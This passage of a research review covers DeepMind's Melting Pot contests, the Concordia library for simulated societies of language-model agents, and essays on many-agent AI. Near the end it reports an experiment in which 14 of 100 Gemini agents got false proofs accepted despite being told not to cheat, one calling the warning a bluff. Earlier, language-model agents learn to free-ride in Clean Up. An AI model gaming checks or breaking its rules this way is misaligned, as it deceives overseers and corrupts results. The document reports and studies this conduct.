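The rankings also proved fragile in the new results. A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and then OPRE. The researchers attribute this mainly to PopArt, a component that keeps very large and very small rewards on a common scale. In 2021 only V-MPO had it, but now all three did. Prosocial agents again did worse on average and were the only ones to beat chance at Clean Up. But this time they were also the best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Stag Hunt, where strangers had exploited them in 2021. Shared reward is therefore not always a handicap with strangers, even in games that tempt players to defect.

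Some of the scores are misleading. In the game Coins, random play did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one type of cooking scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them.

### The 2023 contest

A public contest in 2023 drew more than 600 participants. It used four substrates: Clean Up, a Prisoner's Dilemma for eight players, a planting game in which berries ripen faster if everyone agrees on a colour, and a game about claiming territory. Teams could study 22 public scenarios. The organisers then scored the 23 finalist teams on 51 new scenarios, running each 80 times. Eight finalists beat the best of DeepMind's earlier agents.

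Several of the eight used reinforcement learning, but the winner was a set of hand-written rules for each substrate. In Clean Up, its agents first lined up along the western wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and the others at the wall picked apples for the rest of the game. The cleaners also picked apples once the river was clean or enough other players were in it. In the territory game, the agents began with a fixed series of moves to recognise each other, and they treated any neighbour who did not perform it as a stranger.

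The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the focal players' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots badly off, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two focal agents cooperated with each other but killed the only bot, then divided the territory peacefully. The organisers concluded that future contests should also measure how the bots fare, use more varied scenarios and rank teams on each substrate separately. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes their next contest, which kept the focus on unfamiliar partners.

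Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score* to find out which abilities explained the scores. The organisers had labelled every scenario for 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, and the reanalysis used seven of them. For each entry, it estimated an ability *θ* for each demand and a base rate *ρ* for when a demand was absent. The predicted score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, *θ* for each demand the scenario makes and *ρ* for each one it does not.

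The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, so they did better in scenarios that did not require these social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suspect that several leading teams, including some that trained their agents, gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation was not beneficial. The evidence is only suggestive, because some demands appear in few scenarios, some labels always occur together, and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly. But it fits what the organisers saw in the recordings.

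### Newer methods and language models

Recent papers often test only a few substrates and scale the results in their own ways, so their results cannot be combined into a single record for the suite. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six substrates. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a two-player mining game with three official bots held back from training, and its method outperformed the others it was compared with there. In *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026), the best method scores 100% on Clean Up, a cooking task and a coordination game, and the worst scores exactly 0% on all three. The scale therefore probably runs from the worst method tested to the best, and 100% does not mean that a task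 is solved.

Agents based on language models have knowledge of social life that earlier agents lacked, but at first this did not help them much. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest, where an apple patch dies if players eat its last apple. Agents told to be cooperative earned less than agents told to be selfish, and agents with no such instruction earned the most. The cooperative agents tended not to zap anyone, even though zapping was the only way to stop a player from stripping the trees. In a separate test, greedy bots earned more than the language-model agents.

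*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) had more success by having a language model guess the other players' strategies. The model describes a possible strategy for another player, such as "always defects", and uses it to predict that player's next move. Each guess has a value *V*, which changes by 0.3 × (*r* − *V*) after a prediction, where *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once *V* reaches 0.7, the agent uses the guess to plan its own moves. Starting from zero, that would take four correct predictions in a row.

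This agent did better than reinforcement-learning agents in three of four environments, over 30 scenarios in all, although some of those agents had trained for a billion steps. It received a written description of the game and used a program to plan its routes, while the usual Melting Pot agent works from raw pixels, so the comparison is little evidence about learning to see or move. But it suggests that working out a stranger's strategy during the game can replace a lot of practice.

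Without such help, small language models can fail completely. When Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, had one play Clean Up with basic moves, it fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time, never turned to face the dirt and earned no reward. Small models learned to play competently when given a menu of feasible actions and further training. But in one kitchen game, a pair earned a high reward while one agent did all the work and the other stood idle. In Commons Harvest, the agents learned to preserve the apple patches much better, but their reward hardly changed. Reward can therefore overstate or understate cooperation, even among partners who trained together.

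Much stronger models still struggle with these dilemmas. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026), which Leibo co-authored, extended Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules that players had to discover. In the new Clean Up, players make cleaning tools by picking up two items in the right order, and only 7 of the 16 possible pairs do anything. Each of eight language models played in a team of five copies of itself, which amounts to a universalization test. Each team played the same map five times, for up to 400 steps, and its members kept notes between games but could not talk to each other.

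The models found many of the rules, and almost all of them improved in the second game of Clean Up. After that, fewer and fewer agents cleaned. One wrote that it could rely on the others' cleaning and concentrate on harvesting. The agents were adapting to one another, as the manifesto predicts, but by learning to free-ride. In the orchard, every team ate the last apple before time ran out. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in both games, made the apples last much longer than the others did, but its agents also harvested less patiently after the second game, when they concluded that the others would take whatever they left.

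Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one game. In Clean Up, where one player can keep the river clean for everyone, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after detecting that another player never did. The group collected more apples than any team of identical models except Claude's own, but Claude scored far less than it had with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the orchard, where the others can take any apples one player leaves, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the mixed group stripped the trees as quickly as the weaker teams had.

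## Why did the programme turn to simulated societies of language models?

Leibo and several of his colleagues turned to language models partly because people make, dispute and enforce norms largely in words, and the agents in Melting Pot could not speak. In December 2023, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced Concordia, a library for building what they call generative agent-based models, in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Social scientists have used agent-based models for decades, usually by writing a few rules for each simulated person and observing how the group behaves. In a generative agent-based model, a large language model produces the behaviour instead.

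The new method also reduces how much the modeller has to guess. Game theory requires a known payoff for every combination of choices, and reinforcement learning requires a reward. In Clean Up, for example, the designers had to set the reward for an apple and the amount of dirt that stops the orchard growing. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that researchers often don't know how individual choices combine to produce gains and losses in a real community. A generative model can start without that knowledge because its language model already contains a rough idea of how people behave, including what promises and bribes are. A Melting Pot agent might not learn either concept even after a billion training steps.

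The examples released with the library include a small-town election with a smear campaign, a small business and a quarrel over damaged property.

### One turn in Concordia

A Concordia agent has a long-term memory, *m*, which is a store of English sentences recording what it has observed. The whole store would be too long to put into every prompt, so the agent also has components. Each component searches the memory and keeps a short statement about one subject, such as the agent's character, plans or finances. Together these statements form the working memory, *z*. The agent acts by the rule

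*aₜ ∼ p( · | f(zₜ))*

Here *f* arranges the statements into a prompt that ends by asking what the agent would do next, *p* is the language model's probability distribution over possible replies, and the action *aₜ* is one reply drawn from it. The components usually update in the same way:

*zⁱₜ₊₁ ∼ p( · | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ))*

Component *i* builds a prompt from the memory and the other components, and the model's reply becomes the component's new statement. A designer can also write a component as ordinary code, for example to calculate hunger from the calories an agent has eaten.

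The Game Master, named after the storyteller in games such as Dungeons & Dragons, runs the rest of the world. It has its own memory and components. When an agent attempts an action, the Game Master decides what happens and informs any agents who would have noticed. It also keeps exact records of whatever quantities the experiment needs, such as money or votes, and rejects actions that break the rules for those quantities.

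Suppose Mara, a fisher in an invented village, has 12 coins. She sees that the net-maker is selling his last net for 15 coins, and this observation goes into her memory. Her components now produce text saying that she is careful and dislikes debt, that she has 12 coins, and that she needs a new net to fish the outer reef tomorrow. The language model uses this text to generate her next action, which is to buy the net. The Game Master compares 15 with 12, blocks the sale and records that Mara tried to buy the net but was three coins short. Mara and the net-maker both observe this, but a fisher out at sea does not. On her next turn, with the failure in her memory, Mara may offer to pay the other three coins in fish. If the net-maker agrees and the neighbours hear of it, the village could develop a custom of credit that nobody programmed.

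Ordinary bookkeeping tracks the money in this example. But whether the net-maker trusts Mara depends on a language model's estimate of what is plausible, and so would the Game Master's decision if Mara tried to sneak away with the net.

### What remains of the autocurriculum

Vezhnevets and colleagues base their account of decision-making on the work of James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people act as though they were answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? March and Olsen called this the logic of appropriateness and contrasted it with the logic of consequence, in which people choose whatever will turn out best. Concordia agents follow the logic of appropriateness. Their designers conclude that the agents are neither reinforcement learners nor utility maximisers, since they do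 not adjust their behaviour to increase a reward or compare the expected results of different actions.

That is a fair description of how the agent selects an action, but it may not apply to the language model inside. Developers can train a model with rewards before it goes into Concordia, as they do in the self-play systems that set their own exercises. An agent may also pursue a goal single-mindedly if its prompt describes a person who would. The designers warn that powerful agents of this kind would not necessarily be safer than ones that maximise.

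The manifesto defines a challenge as a change in the value of a policy, which is hard to apply to Concordia. Without a reward, Concordia has no general measure of that value, although an experimenter can track a specific one, such as income. The language model's weights also stay fixed during a run, so an agent adapts only through changes in its memories and its descriptions of itself. A new idea therefore has to spread through what agents say and do in front of one another, and it lasts only while an agent remembers it.

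Vezhnevets and colleagues suggested that agents able to copy and modify one another's habits could support cultural evolution, which resembles the manifesto's cumulative culture loop more than self-play. They also proposed studying whether people who share a resource create rules to govern it. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast had argued from gold-rush California and medieval Iceland that legal order can arise without central enforcement, and Concordia could simulate those societies with different numbers of people. These were plans for experiments, without results.

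Such experiments would be harder to interpret than hide-and-seek. OpenAI's agents had no prior information about ramps, so they learned to use them through interaction. A language model's training data already describes credit, guilds and courts, so if Mara's village adopts credit, the agents may only be reproducing what the model learned from text about villages. Concordia is therefore better suited to showing when agents adopt a familiar institution than to showing that interaction can create a new one.

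The difference also matters for training. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argued in 2024 that the bottleneck in AI was moving from absorbing data to generating it, and they saw interacting agents as a source of new data. Simulated conversations would help only if they contained something the model could not have produced without them.

### The 2024 contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation and DeepMind sponsored a contest at NeurIPS 2024 that applied Melting Pot's method to agents based on language models. Like Melting Pot, it tested agents both as residents and as visitors among unfamiliar partners. The contest ran on version 1.8.9 of the Concordia library and drew 197 participants, with 25 teams submitting agents. Chandler Smith and colleagues published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

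Its five substrates were situations described in text. In the first, friends had to agree on a pub, which might unexpectedly be closed. In the second, merchants haggled over fruit. In the third, workers decided whether to strike, knowing that a big enough strike would raise everyone's wages but that anyone who stayed at work would be paid that day. In the fourth, the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers content. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show discussed a series of small social dilemmas before playing them.

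Every entry used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as the memory, the calculations and the prompts. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the entries on 14 new ones.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 was the theoretical minimum for each scenario and 1 the maximum. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the "rational" agent, and most did about as well or worse. The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it seemed to require. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills that a scenario called for: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents outperformed the baseline mainly at persuasion,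 while the lowest-scoring agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

A group needs these last two skills to maintain an institution, so the result is directly relevant to the manifesto's interest in social dilemmas. But it is weak evidence about language models in general, because Smith and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, which sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. The models of 2026 are far more capable than Gemma 2. Several participants also told the organisers that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the participants had fitted their code too closely to those scenarios.

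Greater capability does not necessarily solve the problem, since the much stronger models in the Clean Up experiment of October 2026 still learned to free-ride. But they could not talk during the game, so the experiment did not test whether they could persuade one another to do their share.

### When does a simulated society tell us about a real one?

A model that predicts how a fishing village will respond to a new rule is useful only if real villages respond in a similar way. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that the new field's highest priority was to find the conditions under which simulated results carry over to the real world, and they proposed a hierarchy of evidence borrowed from medicine.

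The best evidence for a simulation is a comparison with what real people do in the same situation, using data that could not have influenced the model. For a new fishing rule, that means trying the rule in a real fishery, or finding a place that adopted it and whose results were not in the language model's training data. Controlled experiments are the next best evidence, followed by observational data and then agreement with existing theory. A simulation needs less support if researchers use it to choose which rule to try first than if a government uses it to decide which rule to impose.

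Vezhnevets and colleagues also recommend simpler checks. Researchers can reword the prompts and vary irrelevant details to see whether the result holds, since language models are often sensitive to phrasing. They can also test whether a model given someone's background answers as people from that background do. Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who named this property algorithmic fidelity, concluded that researchers must measure it again for each research question. For example, a model may imitate voters well but fishers badly. Vezhnevets and colleagues also cite work by Mohammad Atari and others to support the point that any given model simulates some people better than others.

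The designers list three problems they did not know how to solve. First, a language model's training data may include the experiment it is supposed to predict. The data contain many papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, and researchers can only try to disguise the game with a different story. Second, the model may reproduce a stereotype of a group instead of the way its members live, a problem that could be worse for minorities. Third, nobody knows how to validate a simulation of one particular person.

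The first of these problems weakens the hierarchy more than the paper acknowledges. The paper suggests that a simulated market gains some credibility if its prices move as textbook economics predicts, a kind of support that models built on reinforcement learning have often relied on. But a reinforcement learner that starts from nothing has no knowledge of economic theory, so if its prices follow the demand curve, the incentives in the simulation produced that result. A language model could produce the same result by recalling the theory, so agreement with theory is much weaker evidence for a Concordia simulation.

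*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) illustrates the trouble by comparing the two methods. Dizaji built similar economies in Concordia and in the AI-Economist, an earlier simulation in which reinforcement learners gather wood and stone, trade, build houses and pay taxes to a central planner. Agents could build houses, sell them or sell their building skill. He ran each economy under a "Full-Libertarian" government, a "Full-Utilitarian" one, and a mixed system between the two in which agents voted and the government carried out the result.

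With reinforcement learners, the mixed system had the highest ratio of building to trading. In Concordia, agents seemed to build more houses and trade more skill under the Full-Utilitarian system when the Game Master prioritised equality, and to build and trade more of everything under the Full-Libertarian system when it prioritised productivity. The mixed system did not rank highest in either case.

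Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since the first result is a ratio and the second concerns amounts. But the Concordia results also match what political theory would suggest, with higher equality in the utilitarian state and higher productivity in the libertarian one, and the language model may have reproduced this pattern from its training text. Dizaji describes the work as exploratory and says that the findings need further evaluation. The comparison shows that the choice of method can change the result, but it cannot show which simulation is more accurate without data from a real economy.

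### Norms that nobody can enforce

Leibo and others later applied the logic of appropriateness to AI systems themselves in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The Concordia team had hoped to simulate Hadfield's account of legal order, and Leibo and his co-authors credit her with a critical role in most of the paper's ideas.

The next paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), is about disagreement over what is appropriate. It compares society to a patchwork of communities, each with its own norms. Conflict arises where these communities meet, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The paper argues that societies stay stable without settling such disagreements, because courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise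 keep the conflict from turning violent. People can follow a rule they privately reject, as long as they are under pressure to comply. In the manifesto's terms, these arrangements are institutions for coping with endogenous challenges, which arise from conflict inside a group. The account relies heavily on enforcement, and a 2026 experiment showed what can happen without it.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that six DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library of every proof the system had accepted. Once the system accepted a proof, that problem closed to all the other agents. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that dishonest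 proofs would be rejected.

In the first hour the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a way to get false proofs accepted. Others found its work in the library and copied it, and in less than half an hour the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Nine agents cheated without hesitation, and five more joined after first refusing. Another 24 protested, and the other 62 never noticed. The protesters audited the library, warned their peers, organised a boycott and asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit, but their complaints went to a channel that nobody was watching. The newsletter Import AI (2026) likened the episode to a flash crash and noted that the agents who resisted lacked the tools to stop it.

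This was an endogenous challenge in the manifesto's sense. Each false proof benefited the agent that submitted it and used up a problem the group was supposed to solve. It also made honesty less rewarding for everyone else, because fewer problems remained and the threatened punishment never came. One of the five late converts reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The agents adapted to one another quickly through shared text, without any change to their weights. Concordia's designers were right that habits can spread this way, though in this case the habit was harmful.

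The group had members willing to defend the rule, with 24 protesters to 14 cheats, but they had no way to exclude a cheat, cancel a false proof or reopen a problem. The Next Web's coverage of the study links this to Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities managing a shared resource need graduated penalties and a say in making the rules. It also reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, and that cutting off communication would have left the protesters unable to detect the fraud. The experiment cannot show whether the agents would have built a working institution if they had been given the power to punish. Giving them that power would be a natural next test of the manifesto's claim that social dilemmas lead groups to invent institutions.

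DeepMind had already begun to fund research on such problems. In June 2026, it joined the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders in offering up to $10 million for work on the safety of interacting agents. Google DeepMind's *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another.

### A different claim about societies of agents

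In September 2026 the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays from Google DeepMind, released a broader argument for many-agent AI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) had made a similar case that March in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the idea of a single giant mind that improves itself and, like the manifesto, look to the major transitions in evolution for a precedent.

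None of these writers worked on the manifesto, though the appropriateness paper thanks Agüera y Arcas for conversations about its ideas. The manifesto is about where new abilities come from, whereas their essay is about where ability is located once it exists. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes the essay as placing collective intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", meaning the arrangement that connects the models. The essay adds that a well-organised group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

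Either claim could be true without the other. A team with fixed roles might solve problems that no member could solve alone, even if no member gave another anything new to learn. The hide-and-seek agents did give one another new things to learn, but hiders and seekers achieved nothing as a group. Researchers would test the essay's claim by comparing a team with its best member working alone, giving both the same computing power, but for the manifesto's claim they would have to keep the agents interacting and see whether new skills continue to appear.

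How much agents gain from working together is also disputed. In *What comes after AGI?*, another DeepMind Institute essay, Genewein (2026) treats better coordination among agents as one of four routes from general AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and self-improving AI. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.
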